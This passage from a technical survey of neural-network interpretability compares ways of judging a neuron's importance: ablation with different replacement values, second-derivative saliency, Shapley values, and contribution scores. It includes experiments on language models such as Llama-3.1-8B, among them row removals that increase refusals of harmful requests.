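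The slope of a squared error shrinks along with the error. When the output is 0.1 away from its target, the slope is 0.2, and when it is 0.01 away, the slope is 0.02. The network learned the exception last, so the exception had the largest remaining error and outweighed the other fifteen inputs. Mozer and Smolensky kept training with squared error but measured relevance with the absolute difference between output and target, whose slope has the same size at any distance. This gave scores of 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

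The problem goes beyond this example. Closing a gate scales down all of a neuron's outgoing weights at once, so the gate's slope is the sum of each outgoing weight times that weight's slope. At a minimum of the training error, each weight's slope averages to zero over the training examples. An estimate computed from that same error and those same examples would therefore be zero for every neuron, no matter how much removing it would raise the error.

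Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, dealt with this by using second derivatives, which measure how fast the slope changes. They started from the same idea of importance, the change in error after a deletion, but applied it to single weights, not neurons. For a weight *u* with second derivative *h*, the estimated cost of setting the weight to zero is

saliency = *h* × *u*² / 2

Suppose that training has settled on *u* = 2, and that the error near this value is 3(*u* − 2)². The slope at *u* = 2 is zero, but the second derivative *h* is 6, so the saliency is 6 × 4 / 2 = 12, which equals the error at *u* = 0. A weight of 4 with a second derivative of 0.5 has a saliency of 4, so although it is twice as large, deleting it adds a third as much error.

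The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the error curve is close to a parabola, and that deleting several weights raises the error by the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone. Le Cun and colleagues tested it on a network for reading handwritten digits, with 2,578 adjustable parameters. The summed saliencies predicted the actual rise in error well for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30 percent of the parameters. After that, the predicted and actual errors diverged, partly because interactions between the deleted weights began to matter. Deleting the weights with the lowest saliency first raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first.

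Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, accounted for interactions between weights by using all the second derivatives. They reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights.

### What to put in the neuron's place

A weight of zero means there is no connection, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes an activation of zero as arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component of a language model. Researchers have proposed several alternatives to zero.

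| Method | What replaces the activation | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | The neuron may rarely or never be near zero |
| Mean ablation | The neuron's average over many inputs | The average may also be a value it never takes |
| Resampling | Its activation on another input, drawn at random | The value carries information about that other input |
| Counterfactual ablation | Its activation on a matched input with one detail changed | Someone has to construct the matched inputs |
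| Peak ablation | Its most common activation | This value may be typical of only one kind of input |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage | It takes a separate search for each neuron |

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, point out that replacing a neuron with a constant is the same as deleting it and adjusting the biases in the next layer. Replacing it with zero leaves those biases unchanged, while replacing it with its average activation adds its average contribution to them. Removing a neuron whose activation is always 4 therefore doesn't change the network's output if the average is used. This agrees with the 1988 argument about constant activity, whereas zero ablation contradicts it.

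The choice also matters in the capped example, where replacing neuron 1's activation with zero lowered the output by 3. Suppose that neuron 1's average activation is 1. If we use that average instead of zero, neuron 1 still adds 3, which together with the 2 from neuron 2 reaches the cap of 5, so the output stays the same. Zero ablation measures how much the output depends on neuron 1 being active at all, while mean ablation measures how much it depends on neuron 1 being more active than usual.

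Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's activation can harm performance. The replacement deletes the information the component carried about the input, which is the effect they want to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, an activation copied from another input may cause later layers to process the current input as if it were the other one. The new value may also conflict with the information in other components and produce activations unlike any in training.

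Optimal ablation replaces a component's value with the constant that gives the lowest average loss over a set of inputs. Li and Janson find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the component's average value. They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and its average loss cannot be lower than that of the best constant. Every such replacement deletes all the information the component carried, so they attribute any damage beyond that of optimal ablation to spoofing.

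That extra damage can be large. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small on sentences in which Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives something away, and the model has to name John as the recipient. They ablated attention heads and whole MLP blocks, not single neurons. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. If their account is right, most of the damage the older methods measured in this test was due to spoofing.

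The ranking of the components also changed. Li and Janson compared each ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which they consider the best of the earlier methods where suitable matched inputs exist. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

Optimal ablation also has weaknesses. Li and Janson concede that some spoofing may remain, and that the chosen constant may bring out a mechanism the network did not previously use for the task. They also measure loss against the original model's predictions, not the correct answers. Removing a neuron can therefore never lower the loss, so the measure can't separate neurons that support the right answer from neurons that work against it.

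Peak ablation needs no search by gradient descent. It replaces a unit's activation with its most common value, which Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, take to be the unit's default when the input contains nothing relevant to it. They suggest that moving a unit away from this default adds noise. Their units are entries in the output of attention heads, which don't pass through a function such as ReLU. The activations of most units cluster around zero, but a minority do not, and some have two peaks. If a unit is usually near either −2 or 2, its average could be 0, a value it hardly ever takes. Peak ablation would set it to −2 or 2, a value it often takes, but this could make every input look like the kind that usually produces that value.

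### How much the choice changes the results

Pochinkov and colleagues removed a random half of these units from several models. In Mistral 7B, a language model, accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1 percent to 51.3 with peak ablation, 49.7 with mean ablation and 48.0 with zero ablation. Resampling from random or machine-generated text reduced accuracy to between 17.9 and 27.0 percent. By Li and Janson's argument, the constant that does the least damage gives the best measure, because all constants delete the same information. But peak ablation didn't always do the least damage. The choice among the three constants made no clear difference in a vision transformer, and RoBERTa, another language model, had an accuracy of 11.2 percent with zero ablation and 6.4 with peak ablation after 90 percent of its units were removed.

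Zero and mean ablation should agree when a unit's average activation is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) used both methods on the units that responded most strongly to grammatical errors in seven language models. These units were entries of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. In the five models with average activations near zero, the two methods' results correlated at 0.988 or higher. The correlation was 0.77 in Gemma and 0.54 in GPT-2.

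An older finding was that, in ReLU networks, replacing a neuron's output with its average does more damage than replacing it with zero. Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this in general. They worked with small image classifiers and removed neurons cumulatively, since removing just one often had a negligible effect. Which replacement did more damage depended on the activation function, how the network was trained and the order of removal. The average sometimes did less damage in the first layer, but zero usually did less in the second.

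They found that zero ablation had the clearest advantage in ReLU networks trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen neurons to zero during training. An argument by Li and Janson would explain this. A network trained with dropout learns to treat a zero as the absence of information, so zero ablation causes little spoofing. But dropout also encourages the network to spread the same work over many neurons, so removing any one of them does less damage. Retraining a network with dropout to make ablation more accurate would therefore change the damage one wants to measure.

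Han and colleagues compared three ways of replacing the activations of MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, a large language model. When they removed the neurons that scored highest on language tasks, accuracy on those tasks fell by 19.6 percentage points if the new activations came from the alternative version of each problem, by 8.5 if they were zero and by 6.2 if they were the average. All three methods supported their overall conclusion that different kinds of task depend on largely different neurons, but the size of the effect varied threefold. The alternative problem has a different correct answer, so its activations can push the model towards a wrong answer as well as remove evidence for the right one.

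Tests on attention heads have also given mixed results on how much the choice of replacement value matters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6 points when their outputs were replaced with zero and by 36.3 points when they were replaced with the average. That difference was smaller than the variation between samples of problems. The replacement mattered more in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which removed heads from GPT-2 small one at a time, ranked them by the effect, and tested how well the ranking identified "backup" heads, which can take over when others fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.60 with zero, 0.69 with resampling and 0.75 with the average.

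The average is not always the best replacement, however. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), a study of models that score other models' answers, used zero ablation because mean ablation of neurons gave more variable results. The choice of replacement can also affect what researchers believe a network is doing. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) examined a known circuit by ablating everything outside it. The circuit appeared to reproduce the model's behaviour less well under resampling than under mean ablation, and the paper warns that researchers who had used another method might have found a different circuit. The effect of removing a neuron is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what replaced it.

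### States that the network never met in training

Ablation can create unnatural states, which Arora and colleagues count as a drawback, and these states may reveal little about how the intact network works. Suppose that neurons 1 and 2 always have the same activation, and that a later ReLU neuron receives neuron 2's activation minus neuron 1's. The later neuron is never active, so training doesn't correct its outgoing weight, which happens to be −3. On an input where neurons 1 and 2 are both at 5, replacing neuron 1's activation with zero raises the later neuron's activation to 5, which lowers the output by 15. This 15 counts toward neuron 1's removal effect, although the later neuron contributes nothing in the intact network. Replacing neuron 1's activation with its average, say 4, would reduce that part of the effect to 3.

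Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such a route a hidden pathway. They prove that unnatural states are almost unavoidable when researchers mix neurons' values from different inputs. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur, but combining the first neuron's value from (1, 0) with the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. With enough combinations, this happens for every shape except a box whose sides run parallel to the neurons' axes, where each neuron's range doesn't depend on the others.

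Grant and colleagues call an unnatural state harmless if the next layer's weights cancel the change, since the rest of the network then computes exactly what it would have computed anyway. They reserve "pernicious" for states that activate hidden pathways or cause changes in behaviour that appear only in other contexts. In one example, they shift a small network's activations from one class towards another, and the decision flips as expected. But in one of the two cases, it flips only because of a hidden unit that no natural input of either class activates. Someone who looked only at the output would take this as confirmation that the shift had worked through the network's usual mechanism.

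Li and Janson reply that a neuron's activation can usually be worked out almost exactly from the others in its layer. Nearly any change to a single neuron therefore creates a combination of activations that the network has never produced, and a rule against such combinations would forbid almost every experiment. The rule would also be too lenient in some cases, since a natural activation from a different input can give later layers false information. Li and Janson think a replacement should be judged by whether it does this.

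The objection is also weaker when the purpose is to shrink a network. An engineer who deletes a neuron will use the network without it, so the network's performance in that state is what matters. The engineer can fold the best constant into the next layer's biases, so optimal ablation is a natural measure for this purpose. This reply isn't available to someone who wants to explain the intact network.

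For explanation, it matters how often hidden pathways affect results in practice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models so they would know which interventions depended on those pathways. Each pathway was inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed the model outside its usual range. The interventions changed the residual stream at one position in the text. The altered stream's distance from its nearest natural neighbour was a poor guide to whether an intervention had used a hidden pathway, which supports Li and Janson's view that unfamiliarity alone is the wrong test.

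Liu and Chen therefore developed another test. They reran the model while holding every later MLP neuron within the range it shows on natural inputs that lead to the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did in one experiment on subject-verb agreement, where the search for an intervention had to avoid the directions that normally carry the information. The test often misses pathways in which each neuron stays within its own range but their combination is unusual. None of these interventions removed an individual neuron, so the low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia are only indirect evidence that neuron ablation avoids the problem.

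## The view that importance belongs to groups of neurons

In the capped example, removing neuron 2 has no effect on the output while neuron 1 is in place, but lowers it by 2 once neuron 1 is gone. Removing neuron 1 lowers the output by 3 with neuron 2 in place and by 5 without it. On the third view, a neuron has only a marginal effect, the difference it makes when added to a particular group of other neurons. This effect changes with the group, so none of these figures is the neuron's real importance. Only a group has a definite worth, which is 5 for these two neurons together.

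Someone who holds this view may still want a score for each neuron, if only to decide which to study first. The usual choice is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants.

### The Shapley value

Let *V*(*S*) be the output, or a measure of performance such as accuracy, when the neurons in group *S* are in place and all the others are ablated. Start with every neuron ablated, restore them one at a time in some order, and credit each neuron with the change that its return causes. The Shapley value is the neuron's average credit over all possible orders:

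φ*ᵢ* = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*V*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *V*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of neurons, the sum runs over all *n*! orders in which they can be restored, and *S* is the group restored before neuron *i* in each order. With two neurons, there are only two orders.

| Order of return | Credit to neuron 1 | Credit to neuron 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 first | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Neuron 2 first | 3 | 2 | 5 |
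| Average (Shapley value) | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Integrated gradients gave 3.75 and 1.25, because it raised both activations together. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients extends the Shapley value to quantities that vary continuously, as Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*.

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the total that has all four of these properties, which *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* lists as its axioms:

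- The values add up to the worth of the whole network.
- Two neurons that add the same amount to every group get the same value.
- A neuron that adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- If *V* is the sum of two measures, each neuron's value is the sum of its values for the two.

The proof in *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) also shows how interactions between neurons count toward each neuron's importance. Any *V* is a sum of terms, one for each group of neurons, and each term counts only if its whole group is in place. In the capped example, neuron 1 has a term of 5, neuron 2 has a term of 2, and the pair has a term of −2, because together they produce 5 instead of 7. The first three properties require each term to be split equally among the members of its group, and the fourth allows each neuron's shares to be added up. Neuron 1 therefore gets 5 − 1 = 4 and neuron 2 gets 2 − 1 = 1.

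If the output is a plain sum, only the single-neuron terms remain, and the Shapley value equals both the neuron's contribution and the amount the output loses when the neuron is removed. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) confirmed this in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, using 30 sine waves as inputs. When the output was the sum of the waves, the Shapley values reproduced them exactly. When the sum passed through a function that squeezes it between −1 and 1, the Shapley values no longer matched the waves exactly. In a small network whose units feed back into one another, one unit had a large Shapley value even though its activation never rose above 0.007.

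### Neuron Shapley

Ten neurons form 1,024 groups and can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, so exact calculation is infeasible for any network of practical size. Researchers instead sample many random orders, ablate the neurons one by one in each order, record the change at each step, and average each neuron's results.

Ghorbani and Zou added two shortcuts, each of which reduced the computation by roughly a factor of ten. They stopped working through an ordering of the units once accuracy had fallen below a threshold, and counted the effects of the remaining units as zero. They also kept a range of plausible values for each unit, and continued sampling only units whose range still included the cut-off for the top 100.

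Despite the method's name, their units were filters, or whole channels, rather than single neurons. They ablated a filter by fixing its output at its average. In Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74 percent to 38 percent, and removing 20 lowered it to 8 percent. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. When they chose filters by conductance, they had to remove about twice as many to reduce accuracy to chance.

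This comparison may have been unfair to conductance. A NeurIPS referee for *Neuron Shapley* (2020) noted that the Shapley values were based on 25,000 images and the conductances on only 100, fewer than one for each of the thousand categories. But Ghorbani and Zou also tested both methods with 25 images each. After they removed the 20 filters most specific to carousels, the network recognised 8 percent of carousels if they had chosen the filters by Shapley value, and 40 percent if they had chosen them by conductance.

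The sign of the value also helped in choosing which filters to remove. A second network, with 2,976 filters, identified gender from photographs of faces but made many errors on black women. Ghorbani and Zou computed each filter's value for accuracy on a balanced set of faces, then removed the filters with the most negative values. Accuracy on black women rose from 54.7 to 81.9 percent without retraining, and accuracy on the network's original data fell slightly.

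### From lesion studies to language models

Neuroscientists had used the same calculation earlier. They often infer what a part of the nervous system does from what an animal or patient loses when that part is damaged. A single lesion may have little visible effect if another part can do the same work, so Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, analysed combinations of lesions. One dataset came from worms in which researchers had destroyed some of eight pairs of sensory neurons with a laser. It covered 31 of the 256 possible combinations, so Kaufman and colleagues trained a model to predict the rest. The same pair was the most important for finding each of the four chemicals they examined, while another had a negative value, meaning that on average the worms found the chemicals more easily without it. The method,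 multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, is still used to study patients. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* applies it to 150 brain areas.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, used multi-perturbation analysis to test how misleading it can be to remove one neuron at a time. Their network of 19 neurons played the arcade game Space Invaders. Removing neuron 0 alone hardly affected the score, but multi-perturbation analysis ranked it first. Two connections to neuron 0, which stands for "no action", explain the difference. One excites it, and the other, from the neuron back to itself, inhibits it. If only the inhibitory connection is removed, neuron 0 overrides the other actions and the player freezes. Removing the excitatory connection as well restores the score. Removing neuron 0 itself takes out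 both connections at once, so the harm never appears.

Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that removing neurons one at a time gives a biased ranking of their importance. But single removal is the right test for shrinking the network, since the network plays about as well without neuron 0. The neuron's high Shapley value is useful for explaining how the network works, because it led them to the mechanism that single removal had not revealed.

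The software released with *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* applies the method to units of very different sizes. The smallest were single neurons in networks that had a hidden layer of 200 neurons and read handwritten digits. Removing the 40 neurons with the highest values lowered accuracy to chance in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but only to 50 percent in networks trained without one. Removing the other 160 did not harm the penalised networks.

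In a network that generates faces, the units were 1,987 filters, each given a separate value for every pixel. Removing a cluster of filters responsible for teeth produced faces that smiled with closed lips.

The largest units were the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B. Each expert is an MLP block with thousands of neurons, and the model uses only two of the eight experts in each layer for each token. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest values for arithmetic reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems by 14 percent. Removing a single expert with a high value did about as much damage, and removing the 40 with the highest values reduced accuracy to zero.

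### Critical pathways

An alternative to scoring neurons is to look for the smallest group that reproduces the output when all the others are removed. Khakzar and colleagues show that this may find a different group from the one that originally produced the output. Removing active neurons can open pathways through neurons that were inactive on the original input, and these neurons then help restore the output.

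To demonstrate the problem, they wrote a search procedure that removes the least relevant neurons but never an inactive one, and ran it on VGG-16, an image classifier. About 69 percent of the neurons in the final groups had been inactive in the intact network. They designed the procedure to fail, so this figure shows what can happen when searching for a small group, not what usually happens. With an existing method and a favourable starting point, the figure was about 8 percent.

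They instead select the neurons with the largest contributions, which they call a critical pathway. They estimate each neuron's marginal effect by activation times gradient, or approximate its Shapley value by integrated gradients. Both scores are zero for an inactive neuron. To see what a pathway encoded, they generated images that strongly activated the network while restricting it to that pathway. For a photograph of figs, the images from critical pathways showed figs, while most from the pruning methods looked like noise.

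Khakzar and colleagues form groups within one layer at a time. An inactive neuron therefore has a Shapley value of zero, because ablating other neurons in its layer can't activate it. Ghorbani and Zou form groups across the whole network, which they consider an advantage because it captures interactions between layers. But this allows a neuron that is inactive on an input to receive credit for what it would do if earlier neurons were missing. That credit makes sense if importance includes a neuron's role as a backup, but not if the aim is to explain how the network produced this particular output.

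### Networks that never occur in use

The objection that ablation creates unnatural states applies even more to the Shapley value, because halfway through a random ordering of the neurons, half of them are missing. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) makes the same objection about input features. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that some groups of features should not count at all. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives functions for which an irrelevant feature has a non-zero Shapley value and a relevant one has a Shapley value of zero.

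The objection is weaker against Neuron Shapley than the formula suggests. Inception-v3 stops working once about a tenth of its filters are removed, and Ghorbani and Zou count the effect of removing any more as zero. Their ranking therefore depends almost entirely on networks with at least nine tenths of their filters in place.

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) limit the damage to a network by ablating only a random 5 or 10 percent of its components at a time. They repeat this 50,000 to 200,000 times and use linear regression to find the scores whose sum best predicts the output. Their components were filters and, in a vision transformer, rows of weight matrices. They concede that ablating a component isn't the same as removing it, and claim only to predict the effects of ablation.

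Mixture-of-experts models offer another solution, since they already leave most experts unused on every token. *SHAPE* (2026) approximates the Shapley value using the groups of experts that the model selects, so these groups occur in ordinary use.

### One number per neuron

The Shapley value takes interactions between neurons into account, but it averages over them, which can hide their effects. The NeurIPS referee pointed out that a neuron with a Shapley value of zero may still play a significant role. For example, a neuron might raise the output by 3 when its partner is present and lower it by 3 when its partner is absent. The Shapley value can also hide differences between neurons whose activations are multiplied. If the output is the product of two activations, 10 and 0.1, ablating either one to zero makes the output zero, so each gets half the credit. Kumar and colleagues prove a general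 version of this for input features.

The values also depend on what counts as a unit. Suppose we split neuron 1 of the capped example into two identical neurons that add 3 each. The network computes the same function, but the two halves now have Shapley values of 1.83 each, or 3.67 together, and neuron 2 rises from 1 to 1.33. Integrated gradients still gives 3.75 to the two halves together and 1.25 to neuron 2. The contribution view has the advantage here because the removal effects change most, since removing any one of the three neurons now leaves the output at 5.

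A defender can answer the first complaint by also reporting the interactions. Fakhar and Hilgetag compute the value of a pair treated as a single unit, then subtract each neuron's value when the other is absent. For the capped example this gives 5 − 5 − 2 = −2, which is the pair's term from the proof, and the negative sign indicates that the neurons overlap. Kaufman and colleagues keep terms for larger groups but drop those that barely improve the prediction. Five genes give only 32 terms before any are dropped, but the number doubles with each additional unit.

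### The cost for a large language model

Ghorbani and Zou needed 21 hours on 100 machines to score the filters of Inception-v3. Scoring Mixtral's 256 experts took almost nine days on one graphics processor. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so following 1,000 random orders of them to the end, as in the Mixtral analysis, would take 459 million evaluations, each on a whole set of prompts. Attribution patching, by contrast, needs three passes per pair of prompts.

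The Shapley value therefore remains practical mainly for smaller networks or larger units. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) still defends it as a way to rank neurons in networks that must learn new tasks with limited capacity. For language models, *Hedonic Neurons* (Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues, 2025) looks for groups directly, without the Shapley value. It studies three models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to judge how well a document matches a search query. One of its two measures is the difference between the effect of ablating two neurons together and the sum of their separate effects. A layer of Llama has about 103 million pairs, so the paper estimates this difference from second derivatives instead of ablating each pair, and then groups neurons with their strongest partners.

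On unfamiliar data, ablating these groups reduced performance three to five times as much as ablating groups found by ordinary clustering. However, the method measures the effect on a score computed immediately after the neurons' own layer, so it misses interactions that arise in later layers.

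## Do contribution scores predict what removal does?

If contribution scores predicted the effect of removing a neuron, researchers could rank neurons by importance without ablating each one. They can test this directly by scoring the neurons, ablating them in order of score and measuring how the output changes.

In 2018, Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance by removing the highest-scoring filters from an image classifier. The classifier's prediction changed sooner when they chose the filters by conductance than when they used simpler scores. This kind of test uses only the order of the scores. The same year, Shrikumar and colleagues ran a harder test on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They compared the sums of neurons' scores with the measured change in the output, so the sizes of the scores mattered too. DeepLIFT did well on this test.

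### Weight rows in five language models

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) ran the ordering test on five language models with about 1 to 12 billion parameters. They removed rows of weight matrices, rather than hidden neurons, by setting the weights to zero, and did not retrain the models afterwards. Each row holds the weights that compute one number in the matrix's output.

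LLaMA-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 such rows, and about two thirds of them correspond closely to neurons. The model computes a neuron's activation by multiplying two weighted sums, each from its own row, so zeroing either row silences the neuron. The other rows belong to attention blocks or combine all of a layer's neurons into one entry of the MLP block's output, so the results are only partly about neurons.

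Eswar and colleagues ranked all the rows of each model by seven methods, most of which used 128 short passages of text. They then removed a fixed share of rows from the bottom or the top of the ranking and measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, equal to that of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. If a ranking is good, perplexity should rise only a little when the bottom rows are removed and a lot when the top rows are removed. The table gives the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B with 30 percent of the rows (about 413,000) removed.

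| Ranking method | Perplexity, lowest 30% removed | Perplexity, highest 30% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 762,286 | 645,432 |
| Average size of the row's weights | 1.05 million | 2.03 million |
| Wanda (weight size × typical input size) | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Relevance propagation | 830 | 8.32 million |
| Integrated gradients | 97.8 | 1.40 million |
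| Average rank of the last two methods | 66.1 | 1.54 million |

Removing the rows that mean activation or Wanda ranked lowest left a model that predicted text worse than one that gives every token in Llama's vocabulary the same probability, which would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Ranking the rows by integrated gradients instead of mean activation, and removing the same number, gave a perplexity more than a thousand times lower. All these removals put the model in a state that did not occur in training, but that alone cannot explain such a large difference between them.

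Even so, a perplexity of 97.8 means the model is badly damaged. Before removal, the smaller Llama models in the study have perplexities of 13.3 and 16.5. On eight standard tests, LLaMA-3.1-8B's average accuracy fell from 67 percent to 38 percent after removal by integrated gradients, while models that had collapsed completely still scored around 30 percent. Removing only 10 percent of the rows left accuracy at about 58 percent.

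Perplexity was far lower, at 10.7, when Eswar and colleagues removed only the rows that both integrated gradients and relevance propagation had placed in their lowest 30 percent. Because the two lists differ, this removed less than 30 percent of the model, so the figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table. Still, it suggests that each method alone ranks some vital rows far too low.

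The column for the highest-ranked rows is less informative, because removing 30 percent of the rows at random already destroys the model, and the difference between a perplexity of 1 million and one of 8 million is hard to interpret. Eswar and colleagues subtract the first column from the second to get a "validity gap". By that measure relevance propagation is the best method, even though removing the rows it ranked as dispensable raised perplexity eight times as much as removing those chosen by integrated gradients.

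Smaller removals are easier to interpret. LLaMA-3.2-1B has a perplexity of 16.5 when intact.

| Ranking method, LLaMA-3.2-1B | Perplexity, lowest 5% removed | Perplexity, highest 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 993 | 15,100 |
| Mean activation | 430 | 298,000 |
| Relevance propagation | 21.1 | 387,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 24.8 | 260,000 |

Mean activation was about as good as the attribution methods at finding rows that the model could not lose. It failed at the bottom of the ranking, where it placed many rows that had small outputs but that the model needed. Measuring activations might therefore be enough to find a few important units, but it is not enough to choose unimportant ones to delete.

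### Layers, rows and stable rankings

A ranking can succeed by identifying the right rows, or merely the right layers. To separate these explanations, Eswar and colleagues counted how many rows each method removed from each layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B, then removed the same number from each layer at random. With the counts from integrated gradients, the perplexity was 1,301, far worse than the 97.8 from the method's own choice of rows but far better than the 762,286 from fully random removal. Much of the method's advantage over chance therefore came from sparing the right layers.

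For relevance propagation, choosing rows at random gave a perplexity of 459, better than the 830 from the rows the method chose. At this setting, its scores didn't help find dispensable rows within a layer. This counts against treating such scores as a ranking of individual units, and the overall comparison with other methods doesn't show it.

Researchers also often check whether a ranking stays the same when it is computed from different data. Rankings from 8 passages and from 128 had a rank correlation of 0.9998 for Wanda and 0.994 for mean activation, compared with 0.965 for integrated gradients and 0.913 for relevance propagation. The two most stable rankings were the two that led to perplexities above 100,000. They are probably stable because they depend heavily on properties that vary little between texts, such as the sizes of the weights. A ranking based on such properties is easy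 to reproduce even if it has nothing to do with importance.

### Removing rows to make a model refuse

Perplexity reflects everything a language model does with text, but a second experiment by Eswar and colleagues looked for rows that affect one behaviour, refusing harmful requests. They subtracted the logits of words that typically open a compliant answer, such as "Sure", from those of words that typically open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately". A row that contributes negatively to this difference should push the model towards complying, so removing it should make refusal more likely. The experiment therefore tests the sign of the scores as well as their order.

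They computed the scores on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and looked for rows that contributed more to compliance on the harmful ones. They also lowered the score of any row that mattered for predicting ordinary text. In the instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, removing 1 or 2 percent of the rows was enough to increase refusals of requests about hate and crime. The refusal rate for hateful requests rose from 49 percent to more than 80 percent, while the model refused at most 8 percent of the matched harmless ones.

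Here the choice of individual rows did matter. When rows were chosen by relevance propagation, the edited model refused 81 percent of the hateful requests and 93 percent of those about crime. Removing random rows from the same layers gave refusal rates of 27 and 26 percent. Ranking rows by mean activation cut refusals of hateful requests to 12 percent, the opposite of the intended effect.

The edits had side effects, which shows that the removed rows did more than promote compliance with harmful requests. On a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, refusals rose from 30 percent to between 57 and 88 percent. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 22 to 34 percentage points.

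Integrated gradients and relevance propagation both produced refusal, but through largely different rows. Of all the rows in the top 1 percent of either ranking, only 3 to 6 percent appeared in both. For two lists of 100 rows, that means 6 to 11 in common. This overlap is about ten times what chance would give, but because both lists produced refusal, the experiment doesn't single out either one as the rows responsible for compliance. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of rows can produce the effect, and claim only that their methods find one of them.

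### Keeping the circuit and removing everything else

Researchers can also run the reverse test, keeping the highest-scoring neurons and ablating the others. If the network still shows the behaviour, the neurons they kept form a circuit, a small set of components that can produce the behaviour without the rest.

Arora and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" the reverse. They measured the preference as the logit difference *m* between the right verb and the wrong one. They ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, took those with the highest scores and tested them on 40 other pairs, replacing ablated activations with their averages. Two measures describe how good such a circuit is:

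faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit − *m* with nothing) / (*m* of the full model − *m* with nothing)

completeness = (*m* with everything except the circuit − *m* with nothing) / (*m* of the full model − *m* with nothing)

"Nothing" means every unit under study is ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 and ablating every neuron reduces it to 0.5. If the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is 3.3 / 3.5 = 0.94. If the model without the circuit gives 0.7, the completeness is 0.2 / 3.5 = 0.06.

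The second measure, completeness, detects backups. Suppose two neurons can each produce the whole preference for "are", and a cap stops their effects from adding up. A circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. But the other neuron still produces the answer when the first is removed, so the completeness is also 1, which is as bad as the score for a circuit of neurons that do nothing. Judged by faithfulness alone, the circuit would seem to explain the behaviour fully.

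With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures, while integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well. The circuit was a tiny fraction of the candidates, because the experiment counted each MLP neuron separately at every position in the sentence. RelP also did better than integrated gradients when Arora and colleagues computed the contribution scores without matched sentences, using zero as the baseline.

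This is strong evidence that a contribution score can rank the right neurons highest, and unlike the audit of weight rows, it concerns neurons in the strict sense. However, the sentences came from only four simple templates. The attention heads also stayed active throughout, and the 200 neurons are sufficient for agreement only in combination with them.

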